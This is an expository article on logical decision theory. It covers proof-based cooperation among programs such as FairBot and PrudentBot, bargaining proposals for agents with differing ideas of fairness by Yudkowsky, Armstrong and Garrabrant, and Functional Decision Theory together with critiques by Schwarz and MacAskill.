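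This matters whenever one program has to prove that another program's search will fail. CupodTrollBot, for example, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent is CupodBot itself. Against DupocBot it finds no such proof, so it cooperates. DupocBot cooperates if it can prove within *k* symbols that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. To do so, it must prove that CupodTrollBot's search through all proofs of up to *k* symbols fails, which may take more than *k* symbols. If the proof fits, both cooperate; otherwise DupocBot defects and CupodTrollBot gets nothing.

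The same question affects PrudentBot. Critch and colleagues had asked whether a version with a limit on proof length exists. Duclaux and colleagues wrote one but could not determine whether it cooperates with its own copies. To cooperate with a copy, it must prove that the copy would defect against DefectBot, which means proving that the copy's search would fail. Barasz and colleagues used PA+1 for this proof, but a program with a length limit can only be given a higher limit. If the necessary proofs don't fit within the limit, this PrudentBot defects against both its copies and DupocBot, and so loses the cooperation that made PrudentBot attractive.

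### A fixed test is not a decision theory

FairBot, PrudentBot and DupocBot don't use the payoffs. If mutual defection gave each player 4 instead of 1, two FairBots would still cooperate and get 3 each, although both would do better by defecting. Each program tests one or two fixed statements, which a person chose after studying the Prisoner's Dilemma. A UDT agent is supposed to choose for itself by comparing its possible policies. FairBot's success proves that differently written programs can cooperate safely in a single round, but it doesn't provide the logical counterfactuals that UDT needs. A designer who follows CDT could also have good reason to submit FairBot, so it is debatable whether this kind of cooperation needs LDT.

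A program can go wrong when it reasons about the consequences of its own move, as one of the corrections in Duclaux and colleagues' paper shows. Critch and colleagues had described a program called DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a high enough limit on its proof search, it defects against every program. In ordinary logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So a proof that DIMCID defects can be extended by a line or two to prove that if it cooperates, its opponent defects. Finding that proof makes DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists whatever the opponent would really have done. An agent that chose among its options by looking for proofs of ordinary "if" statements could reject a good option in the same way.

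Using a fixed test also requires choosing which agreement to test for. Mutual cooperation is the natural choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But Barasz and colleagues note that in games with several good outcomes, programs modeled on FairBot would face a coordination or bargaining problem that their paper doesn't solve.

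## Bargaining with agents who disagree about what is fair, 2013 to 2017

Löb's theorem doesn't help programs choose among several good agreements. Even if two programs can each prove that the other will keep any bargain they make, they can still end up with nothing if they search for proofs of different bargains.

### Taking less, provided the other side loses too

Yudkowsky's post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* came out of a 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organization he co-founded. With his payoff of 2 for mutual defection in each round, the four-round Prisoner's Dilemma between agents who can read each other's code has these totals:

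| Agreement | You | The other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate in every round | 12 | 12 |
| The other agent defects in one round | 9 | 14 |
| Both defect in every round (the fallback outcome) | 8 | 8 |

Yudkowsky would refuse the second agreement, which gives you 1 more than the fallback outcome and the other agent 6 more. But if you accept only the result you consider fair, you end up at (8, 8) with every agent who honestly disagrees with you, even slightly.

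Suppose the other agent sincerely thinks the fair result is 11 for you and 13 for itself. (Yudkowsky's figures are loose here, because with these payoffs it could get at most 12⅔ while you get 11.) If you agree to this, you reward agents for having such ideas. Yudkowsky suggests settling instead on something like (10, 11), where the other agent gets 11 rather than the 12 it would have got by sharing your idea of fairness. From its point of view, you also lose by being stubborn, because you get 10 rather than the 11 it would have given you. Neither of you rewards the other for a skewed idea of fairness, and both of you do better than 8.

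The workshop's participants had written a definition of unexploitability on a whiteboard. It assumes a "magical" rule that picks out a fair outcome, *N*. A rational agent should do worse than *N* only if its opponent also does worse than *N*. If bargaining fails, the agent should do worse than the Nash equilibrium, here (8, 8), only if its opponent does too. An agent that meets this definition never gives in to blackmail, because paying would leave it worse off and the blackmailer better off. Yudkowsky noticed that the definition permits bargains between the fair outcome and the equilibrium.

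To find such a bargain, each agent makes a list of offers. The first is the outcome it considers fair, and each later one is worse for both sides and more unfair to the agent. Yudkowsky's example begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). An agent may end its list well above the fallback outcome if the offers become too lopsided. The two agents then look for an outcome that both lists allow.

Suppose you use this list and there are 200 points to share. The other agent thinks it deserves 104 of them, and its list begins (96, 104), (95, 102), (94, 100). Both lists have (92, 96) as their fifth entry, so the agents settle there. The other agent would have got 100 by agreeing with you. If it had claimed 108, the agents would have settled at (84, 92). For each extra point it claims, it loses one point and you lose two.

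Yudkowsky argues that an agent also loses by being too generous, because opportunistic opponents will take whatever it concedes. So every agent has a reason to adopt the idea of fairness that it expects others to have. He calls this shared idea of fairness the "Galactic Schelling Point", after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate on an obvious choice without communicating.

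An agent also has to consider the other side's alternatives. Suppose a buyer wants paperclips at an unfairly low price, and the seller agrees but supplies only half as many. This does not penalize the buyer if they can buy the other half from another seller on the same terms.

### Why efficient bargaining rewards liars

The settlement at (92, 96) wastes 12 of the 200 points. Stuart Armstrong's *In the Pareto world liars prosper* had already given a reason to expect some waste. Armstrong considered procedures that take two players' stated utilities and select an outcome, which may be a lottery between several options. He proved that if a procedure always selects an outcome on the Pareto frontier, and selects a symmetric outcome whenever the stated utilities are perfectly symmetric, then in some situations a player gains by lying.

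His proof uses two problems with five options each. Player X's utility comes first:

| True utilities, first problem | True utilities, second problem | Stated utilities after a lie |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.95, 0.95) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.95, 0.4) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) |

1. If both players are honest, the two conditions require (0.95, 0.95) in the first problem and (0.55, 0.55) in the second.
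2. In the first problem, Y can lie by claiming that the second option is worth only 0.4 to him. In the second problem, X can lie by exaggerating the value of two options. Both lies produce the numbers in the last column, so the procedure must respond to them in the same way.
3. The frontier for these stated numbers has two parts. One consists of lotteries between (0, 1) and (0.95, 0.4), and the other of lotteries between (0.95, 0.4) and (1, 0).
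4. If the procedure picks a lottery from the first part, Y's lie pays. In the first problem, the two options are really worth 1 and 0.95 to him, so a lottery between them is worth more than the 0.95 he would get by being honest.
5. If it picks (0.95, 0.4) itself or anything from the second part, X's lie pays. In the second problem, those options are really worth 0.6 and 1 to her, and honesty would get her only 0.55.

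Lying works only if the liar knows the other player's preferences and is believed. One reader called the result a special case of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which economists already knew. A procedure can avoid the problem by giving up Pareto optimality. For example, if the players toss a coin and let the winner decide everything, neither has any reason to lie.

Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, then asked how much a liar can gain. One procedure he examined was the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two players' gains over the fallback outcome. A liar who knows the other player's preferences can pick any option that is better for both than the fallback outcome and claim that all the others are worse for him than no deal. The procedure then chooses that option. The honest player gets slightly more than the fallback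 outcome and thinks it was a good deal. If both players lie like this, they usually end up with no deal.

A follow-up post, *Lying in negotiations a maximally bad problem*, extends the result to every bargaining solution that depends only on the players' utilities and the fallback outcome. Agreeing on a solution only determines which outcomes a well-informed liar can choose from. The post adds that leaving the frontier isn't enough to make a procedure safe. Only variants of the coin toss seem safe, and they give up most of the gains from trade. It also suggests inspecting the opponent's code or history, hiding one's own preferences, and dealing with many partners at once.

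According to Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to found, he devised his proposal in response to Armstrong's first proof and wanted to stay as close to the frontier as he could. The two men addressed different kinds of dishonesty. An agent whose code is open can't easily lie about its utilities, but its designer can still give it a self-serving idea of fairness, which the agent will hold sincerely.

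### Giving each side what the other thinks fair

Armstrong replied to Yudkowsky's post with a simpler rule, under which each player receives what the other considers fair for them. In the four-round example, you think (12, 12) is fair and the other agent thinks (11, 13) is. You therefore get 11 and it gets 12, which is better for both than (10, 11). Armstrong argued that this is the best possible result if neither player may receive more than the other thinks they deserve. Neither can gain by exaggerating, because each player's fair point affects only the other's payoff.

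The same feature led to the main objection. If the other agent raises its claim and decides that 9 is fair for you, you lose 2 and it loses nothing. A commenter imagined "pirates", who put their own payoff first but break ties by choosing the outcome that is worse for the other player. Pirates are as rational as other players by the usual standard, and under Armstrong's rule they would push your share as low as they could. A less spiteful agent could threaten to do the same. Armstrong agreed that this was possible, especially if the players can negotiate, but thought that every system has the problem. Even when a coin toss decides who is in charge, a player can threaten to be a worse dictator unless the other promises to be a better one.

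Another commenter pointed out that Armstrong's rule is Yudkowsky's with the penalty set to zero. In the example with 200 points, Armstrong's rule gives (96, 100), while Yudkowsky's list gives (92, 96). A list with smaller penalties would give a result in between. If two agents disagree honestly, both do better with smaller penalties, and one reader concluded that each agent would make its penalties as small as possible. The commenter who had raised the pirates expected highly intelligent agents with open code to do the same, and called the penalty the "training wheels" of cooperation.

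Yudkowsky answered that the penalty has to be large enough for a mixed population. Suppose that most agents consider 100 points each to be fair, but a few pushovers will accept 90 and let the other side have 110. Under Armstrong's rule, an agent that demands 110 still gets 100 from ordinary agents and 110 from pushovers, so demanding 110 beats demanding 100 if there are any pushovers. Once everyone demands 110, two agents who meet get only 90 each. With the penalties in Yudkowsky's list, an agent that demands 110 gets 90 from ordinary agents, so it does better than by demanding 100 only if more than half the population are pushovers. The right penalty thus depends on the rest of the population, which an agent can't work out from its own code or its opponent's.

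### Refusing some of the time

A Responder in the Ultimatum Game can only accept or refuse an offer. But the Responder can still produce an average result between the fair outcome and the fallback by accepting an unfair offer only some of the time.

An early version of this idea appeared in a comment under Yudkowsky's post. If you think (12, 12) is fair and the other agent proposes (11, 13), you can accept with 80% probability. The other agent then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as it would have got by agreeing with you. You expect 10.4. The commenter added that you could lower the probability slightly so that the other agent expects a little less than 12.

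Arbital's entry applies the idea to an Ultimatum Game over $10. An LDT Proposer offers $1 to a CDT or EDT Responder, who accepts it. If the roles are reversed, the CDT or EDT Proposer offers $9 because it predicts that the LDT Responder will refuse anything less. When both agents use LDT, the theory gives no clear answer. Each wants the other to give in to its stubbornness, which leads to a commitment race.

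Yudkowsky's informal solution, reported on the page from private discussions, starts with a Responder who regards $5 as fair. This Responder shouldn't refuse every lower offer, because then two agents whose fair points were $5 and $4.99 would get nothing. Nor should it accept every lower offer, because the Proposer would predict this and offer less. If the offer is *x*, the Proposer keeps 10 − *x* when the Responder accepts. For the Proposer to expect no more than $5, the probability of acceptance must be at most 5/(10 − *x*). Yudkowsky wants it to be slightly lower, and Arbital gives this formula as an example:

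*p* = (5/(10 − *x*))^1.01

The Responder accepts an offer of $4 about 83% of the time. The Proposer can therefore expect $4.98 by Arbital's calculation, which uses this rounded figure, or $4.99 by the exact formula. The Responder can expect about $3.33. If the Proposer honestly thought that $4 was fair, the disagreement costs the two of them about $1.68 on average. Under Armstrong's rule, the Proposer would get $5 and the Responder $4, a loss of only $1, but a Responder who can only accept or refuse cannot carry out that rule.

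A Proposer can protect itself in the same way from a Responder who insists on $9. It can offer $5, or it can offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. The Responder rejects the $1 offers, so it gets $4.50 on average. Arbital recommends treating even a simple robot this way if someone designed it to refuse less than $9, because otherwise people would build such robots. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a field that yields a disappointing grain harvest, because nobody set the yield by predicting how the farmer would respond.

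The formula's penalty for low offers is so small that a few lenient Responders can make such offers profitable. A Proposer who offers $4 loses less than a cent on average when the Responder follows the formula, and gains a dollar when the Responder is a pushover who always accepts. Offering $4 is therefore profitable if 1% of Responders are pushovers. Arbital gives a similar example with "doves" who accept $3 offers 90% of the time. If everyone else accepts them 70% of the time, offering $3 becomes profitable once more than one Responder in fourteen is a dove. Responders who expect doves in the population should refuse low offers with a higher probability than the formula gives.

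The rule also depends on knowing what a deal is worth to the other side. In another example on the page, a car is worth $5,000 to its only seller and $8,000 to the only buyer, so a sale creates $3,000 of value. If the seller thinks an equal split is fair, she wants $6,500. But if the buyer convinces her that the car is worth only $6,000 to him, she considers $5,500 fair and accepts it with certainty, so he gains $1,000 by lying. Refusing some offers at random protects a bargainer from self-serving ideas of fairness, but not from the lies about utilities that Armstrong had studied.

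### What people accept

Arbital compares the formula with the behavior of human Responders, using acceptance rates from a paper that it doesn't name. It also gives rates for people who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a short set of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. The table shows how often Responders accept each offer, followed by how much the Proposer can expect to make:

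| Offer | Formula | Average person | High CRT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100%, $5.00 | 96%, $4.80 | 99%, $4.95 |
| $4 | 83%, $4.99 | 79%, $4.74 | 92%, $5.52 |
| $3 | 71%, $4.98 | 45%, $3.15 | 51%, $3.57 |
| $2 | 62%, $4.98 | 27%, $2.16 | 33%, $2.64 |
| $1 | 55%, $4.97 | 20%, $1.80 | 26%, $2.34 |

Published experiments show the same pattern, though the numbers vary. In *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* (2011), participants accepted 98% of equal splits, 45% of offers of three-tenths of the money, 17% of two-tenths and 11% of one-tenth. People with higher Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) scores accepted more of the unfair offers (correlation 0.27) but were no more likely to accept equal ones. Calvillo and Burgeno (2015), in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, also found a positive relationship.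 Of their 184 participants, 54.3% accepted an unfair offer.

People don't behave as CDT recommends, since a CDT Responder would accept every offer in the table. A Proposer who faces an average person does best by offering $5, although offering $4 is almost as profitable. People reject offers of $3 or less much more often than the formula recommends. Arbital suggests that people who reject these offers may be discouraging Proposers who hope to meet a dove. People with high CRT scores are more lenient, and a Proposer who knew their scores would gain by offering them $4, so they are exploitable by Yudkowsky's standard.

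These rates are averages over many people, so they don't show that anyone refuses at random. If 79% of people always accept $4 and the rest never do, the Proposer faces the same odds as with a single Responder who accepts 79% of the time. The CRT results are also hard to interpret, because people who reflect more accept more low offers. This brings them closer to the CDT answer, but for offers of $3 or less it also brings them closer to Yudkowsky's formula.

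Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003) that people refuse the same offer at different rates depending on what else the Proposer could have offered. According to Arbital, people are far more likely to accept $2 if they know that the experimenter doesn't allow higher offers. An LDT Responder would also accept then, because refusing $2 can't lead a Proposer to offer more. Arbital's interpretation is that this suggests people act somewhat like agents who know that others are predicting them. A simpler explanation is that people resent a Proposer who could have been more generous. Falk and colleagues conclude only that people's refusals can't depend on the distribution of money alone. Their result counts against theories in which people simply dislike unequal outcomes, but it doesn't favor LDT over ordinary resentment.

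### Fair sets and cooperative oracles

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, June 2017) began a series of posts that formalized Yudkowsky's proposal. Garrabrant developed the ideas with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. The players are programs that predict one another by consulting a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if that program consults the same oracle. The oracle avoids contradictions by sometimes answering at random.

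A reflective oracle can leave the result of a game open. Suppose that each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with the same probability as the other. Both could cooperate with probability 0, 1 or anything in between, and the oracle's answers would be correct each time. A cooperative oracle settles such cases in the players' favor, so here it would select cooperation with probability 1. Only the goals of the players in the game count, because for every possible program with some goal, there is another with the opposite goal.

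The second post, *Cooperative Oracles Nonexploited Bargaining*, replaces the fair point with a fair set. This is the set of all outcomes in which a player doesn't feel exploited. The player may be perfectly happy to exploit others. An outcome, *r*, assigns each player a strategy, meaning a probability for each of that player's actions. The bargaining procedure has two steps:

1. Find the outcomes that belong to every player's fair set.
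2. Among these, choose one that is Pareto optimal, meaning that it is on the Pareto frontier of this smaller group. If there are several, choose any of them.

The first step would fail if the fair sets had no outcome in common, so the post restricts what a fair set can be. For each player *i*, there must be a function *fᵢ* that takes an outcome and returns the strategies that player *i* would consider acceptable in response. The player's fair set consists of the outcomes in which their own strategy is one of these. The function must always return at least one strategy, so that each player has some response that avoids exploitation, whatever the others do. If it returns two strategies, it must also return every mixture of them. Finally, the function must have a closed graph, a kind of continuity that keeps the acceptable responses from jumping abruptly when the others make a small change.

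The theorem states that if every fair set meets these conditions, some outcome belongs to all of them, and at least one such outcome is Pareto optimal within the group. The proof combines the functions into one function from outcomes to sets of outcomes. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some outcome belongs to the set that this function assigns to it, so it belongs to every fair set. One can find a Pareto optimum by keeping only the shared outcomes that are best for player 1, then the ones among these that are best for player 2, and so on.

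The post gives three two-player examples, using a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Player 1 cooperates with probability *p* and player 2 with probability *q*, so their expected payoffs are 2*q* − *p* and 2*p* − *q*.

- **Equal treatment.** Each player feels exploited if the other gets more. Player 1 accepts any outcome where *p* ≤ *q*, and player 2 accepts any where *q* ≤ *p*. They share the outcomes where *p* = *q*, and the best of these is certain cooperation, which gives each player 1.
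- **Conflicting claims.** Each player thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other player 0.8. For every unit by which it falls short of 1.1, it requires the other to fall at least 0.1 below 0.8. Player 1 therefore accepts outcomes where *p* ≤ (40*q* + 23)/70, and player 2's condition mirrors this. The best shared outcome is *p* = *q* = 23/30, which gives each player about 0.77.
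- **A player who always cooperates.** Player 1 wants equal treatment, as in the first example, but player 2 accepts any outcome in which player 2 cooperates. Player 1 can then cooperate with any probability. All of these outcomes are Pareto optimal, so the procedure doesn't determine which one the players get.

The second example corresponds to Yudkowsky's descending lists. Armstrong's rule would have given each player 0.8, and the penalty of 0.1 per unit lowers this to 0.77. Without some such tolerance, even tiny disagreements can prevent any cooperation. Suppose player 1 accepts only outcomes where *p* ≤ *q*, but player 2 always insists on cooperating with a probability 0.01 lower than player 1's, or not at all if that is impossible. The only outcome both accept is mutual defection. Two bargainers whose fair points are $5 and $4.99 can get nothing for the same reason.

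The theorem guarantees an outcome that nobody regards as exploitation, but the outcome may still be bad. Its conditions allow a player to consider an outcome fair only if that player defects, and two such players defect against each other. The third example shows the opposite problem, where players accept too much and the theory makes the remaining choice arbitrarily. Garrabrant stopped writing the series so that a co-author could turn it into a formal paper. When a reader later asked for the paper, Garrabrant pointed to another contributor's forum post.

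### Where the fair point comes from

None of these proposals derives the fair point. Yudkowsky hoped that a good account of how to use the fair point would suggest what it should be. Garrabrant thought the group had made progress by turning a question for all the players together into the question of what each player individually considers fair for itself, but he described that question as "still wide open".

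The incentives that Yudkowsky describes would keep almost any shared idea of fairness in place. Suppose everyone believes that the Responder should get $7 of the $10. Responders then accept a lower offer, *x*, with a probability just under 3/(10 − *x*). A Proposer who offers less than $7 therefore expects to get slightly less than the $3 they would keep by offering $7. The rule favors an equal split only if agents already think that an equal split is fair.

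Arbital suggests the Shapley value, which gives each participant their average contribution over every order in which the group could have formed. When two people can produce nothing separately, each gets half of what they produce together. That gives $5 each in the Ultimatum Game, but only because dollars provide a common unit. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post preferred the Nash bargaining solution, since rescaling a player's utilities doesn't change the outcome it selects. He called it the only reasonable rule with this property, but economists have proposed others.

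Evolution might explain why people tend to agree on equal splits. In *The emergence of bargaining inequity*, O'Connor (2016) notes that philosophers such as Brian Skyrms and Jason Alexander have used evolutionary game theory to explain these splits, but that people outside the laboratory rarely divide resources equally. Even a complete explanation of human norms wouldn't show what agents with a different history would consider fair.

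Later bargaining solutions, including the 2022 ROSE value, derive a division from stated assumptions, but an agent who rejects one of those assumptions can sincerely arrive at a different division. No published work appears to have derived a unique fair division from the agents' decision theory alone.

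## Functional decision theory and its critics, 2017 to 2026

An LDT Responder refuses a low offer because the Proposer may have chosen it by predicting the reply. Most academic decision theorists reject this kind of reasoning, and its developers had written little for them before Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *Functional Decision Theory*. Under their theory, FDT, an agent should ask which output of its own decision function would be best. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) says he refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it.

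### The formula

FDT takes most of its machinery from CDT. In both theories, the agent has a probability distribution *P*, a graph *G* that shows what depends on what, and an observation *x*. It compares actions by their expected value, E(*V*), after performing Pearl's surgery, which the formulas write as "do". The agent picks the action *a* that maximizes:

- **CDT:** E(*V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)
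- **FDT:** E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

A CDT agent intervenes on ACT, the variable for its physical action. An FDT agent intervenes on a variable for the output of its decision procedure on inputs *P*, *G* and *x*. This variable is part of the agent's model, so the model has to refer to itself. This self-reference is harmless because the agent doesn't need to know the variable's value in advance, and programs can refer to their own text, as Howard's MIRROR does.

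The graph *G* must also show which other things depend on the procedure's answer. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems "subjunctively depend" on a function if both compute it. Two calculators working on the same sum are connected in this way, but their colors are not, even if both are pink. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) extends the idea to predictors. If you predict that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42, you and the calculator both depend on addition.

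In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays against a twin who reasons exactly as she does. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Arrows lead from the shared decision function to both players' moves, so an FDT agent reasons as follows:

1. If the function returns "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000.
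2. If it returns "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000.
3. So it returns "cooperate".

A CDT agent defects, as she would against any other copy. The FDT agent still cooperates if the twin occasionally makes mistakes. If the twin carries out the function wrongly 1% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting, the same as in Newcomb's problem.

EDT agents also cooperate with a twin, so it takes a different problem to separate FDT from EDT. Philosophers had long criticized EDT with examples like the gene that causes both a disease and a harmless habit. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend dropping the standard version of this example, because an EDT agent who knows her own desires can avoid the mistake. They prefer a case called XOR blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumor of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor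 finds out whether the rumor is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of these is the case:

- She has no termites and will pay.
- She has termites and won't pay.

An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying would prove that her house has no termites. The predictor can therefore collect $1,000 from any EDT agent whose house has none. FDT and CDT agents both refuse, because whether they have termites doesn't depend on their decision.

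### Earlier theories and the name LDT

In the FDT formula, what the agent sees only determines which variable she intervenes on, as the input does in Dai's UDT. It doesn't change her probabilities, because the formula contains no condition "OBS = *x*".

This matters in a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city if you promise to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. Once you are in the city, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money, so the driver usually leaves their followers behind. An FDT agent in the city still compares the whole results of the two answers:

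- **Pay:** 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- **Don't pay:** 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

She pays. By the same reasoning, an FDT agent pays in counterfactual mugging, where a TDT agent refuses. FDT thus combines TDT's surgery on a graph with UDT's rule against updating. Under the formula, an agent chooses a single action, as in UDT1. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their footnotes that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, and that they left it out for simplicity because the difference matters only when several agents are involved. Cooperation involves several agents, and choosing single actions can fail there, as it does for the two numbered copies who must give different answers.

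The umbrella term "logical decision theory" comes from the same circle. Arbital's *Logical decision theories* uses it for every algorithm that follows some version of the rule "Decide as though you determine the logical output of your decision algorithm", and lists FDT as one variant. Usage is loose, however, and Demski has described FDT itself as a deliberately vague umbrella term, with UDT as the more concrete theory.

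### Judging theories on fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers end up with more utility. The claim covers only fair problems, where the outcome depends on the agent's behavior alone, and it assumes that the agent's beliefs are accurate. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than CDT or EDT. They don't claim a proof, and their definition of fairness is too informal to support one.

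Schwarz objects that the whole dispute is about what "depends on" means. A causal decision theorist can say that the payoff in Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't affect, so the problem isn't fair. If "depends on" means correlation, EDT will often do better. He sees no neutral reading on which FDT always does best.

Schwarz also offers a case in which FDT agents seem to do worse than CDT agents. A man is deciding whether to have children, and he knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT tells him to have children, while a CDT agent in his position stays childless and happy. A commenter replied that FDT at least makes it more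 likely that such people exist. Schwarz saw no meaningful statistical sense in which that made them better off.

In comments on another critique, Demski answered by defining success exactly, using a one-player game drawn as a tree of chance events and choices. A UDT agent follows the policy with the highest expected value according to the probabilities at the start of the tree, so no other policy can beat it by that measure. Trees of this kind also can't represent a problem that rewards agents for how they think. The result is clear, but a causal decision theorist wants to know what to do at the branch the player has reached, not which policy was best at the start.

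### Acting on what you already know

Schwarz holds that only the branch the player has reached matters. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and nobody will ever blackmail you again. An FDT agent may refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be threatened this way. Schwarz calls this recommendation insane because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

Whether FDT recommends refusing blackmail depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts the victim's response. In the paper's example, a blackmailer demands $1,000 to stop a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage, and she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A victim who always pays loses $1,000, while one who always refuses loses $1,000,000 whenever she wrongly expects payment, so refusing is better only if she makes this mistake less than 0.1% of the time.

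The philosopher William MacAskill made the conflict starker with a case called Bomb, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you and left a note saying that she put the bomb in Left only because she predicted you would take Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

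FDT recommends taking Left, because if your procedure returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too, and the box would have been empty. MacAskill proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs to rule out such advice. Under this principle, if you are certain what situation you are in and what each option will give you, you should take the option that gives you the most.

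Demski compared this objection to criticizing a good bet because it lost. Before the prediction, a policy of taking Left carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, while a policy of taking Right almost certainly costs $100. Left is the better policy unless avoiding that death is worth more than $10²⁶ to you, and people accept far larger risks to save far less than $100. But the person in front of the boxes can still choose Right, unlike a gambler whose dice have landed. The comparison works only if you already think she should treat the policy as binding.

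Armstrong pointed out that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying the driver who brought you out of the desert. This is a good argument against the principle for anyone who thinks a rational person would pay. It would presumably not persuade Schwarz, who accepts that irrational people do better in some situations.

Another commenter pointed out that Bomb doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, you know from seeing a bomb that the predictor made a mistake, and even a UDT agent takes Right. If it saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. A selfish person would still take Right, because a simulation loses nothing by doing so and a real person survives. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it scores whole histories of the world without marking anyone as "me". The commenter considered this a real problem for applying UDT to humans,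 but not for designing an AI, which needn't be selfish.

Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts. These cases show that FDT has unwelcome implications, but they can't refute someone who is willing to accept those implications.

### When two machines run the same function

An FDT agent needs to know which parts of the world compute its decision function. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which parts do. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two machines compute different functions if the sign means "negative" abroad, but the same function in different notation if it means "positive" there. Nothing inside the machines determines which is true. Likewise, whether a predictor has run your algorithm would depend on how someone chooses to interpret her computer.

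Armstrong replied that the notation doesn't matter, because anyone can translate between the two calculators. If your simulation answers in French, you can still compare the case where you both take one box with the case where you both take two. That works when a translation is easy to find, but MacAskill raised a harder case. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs very many algorithms under different translations. If some part of the American economy happened to match FDT's algorithm under one of them, an FDT agent would have to imagine the economy changing with its choice. Demski agreed that a satisfactory account must rule this out and that nobody had one. He added that anyone who thinks consciousness depends on computation needs such an account too. The problem is still unsolved, but if he is right, it is not unique to FDT.

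Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and English people two, and the predictor bases its prediction on nationality. MacAskill argues that FDT would treat the link as a mere correlation and recommend both boxes, even though the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. Armstrong accepted that FDT recommends both boxes here but denied that this was a problem, because taking one box won't make an English person Scottish and so can't get them the million. This seems right to me by FDT's own logic, but it means the theory recommends taking one box in fewer cases.

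 Most real predictions of human behavior rely on patterns like this one.

MacAskill also objects that FDT's recommendations change abruptly. If a simple physical cause were turned into a full predictor in tiny steps, FDT would at some point switch from taking two boxes to taking one. Defenders answered that every theory has such jumps, just as a traveler who always books the cheaper of two hotels will switch when a price changes by a cent. The comparison holds only if the prediction can depend on the agent's decision to varying degrees, so that the value of one option gradually overtakes the value of the other. FDT's graphs allow this in principle, since an arrow can have an error rate, but nobody has shown how to calculate that rate for a partly formed predictor.

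Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no general method for finding these dependencies, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. The older difficulty of logical counterfactuals is part of it, and Schwarz adds two specific worries:

- An agent who supposes that her function returns something it doesn't, while remaining certain of basic arithmetic, no longer has coherent probabilities, because arithmetic implies that the supposition is false.
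- If FDT's answer to one problem were different, its answers to other problems might be different too. An agent might then choose an act in one problem for the sake of its benefits in another.

### How much similarity cooperation needs

Two agents can follow the same theory without running the same procedure. *Functional Decision Theory* describes ten people who must each decide whether to spend $1,000 on voting, and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. FDT agents are supposed to vote because they see that they all reason alike. With these stakes, they don't have to be very alike. If each of the other nine matches your decision to vote with probability *q*, independently of the rest, voting is worthwhile when *q*⁹ is above 0.001, which means *q* above about 46%. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, the threshold is 71%.

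Those figures show how strong the connection must be, but not where it comes from. Armstrong proposed one source in his work on anthropic decision theory, which deals with agents who may have copies. A linking is a belief that certain agents' decisions go together. It is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. Armstrong's agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then chooses as if it controlled all the linked decisions.

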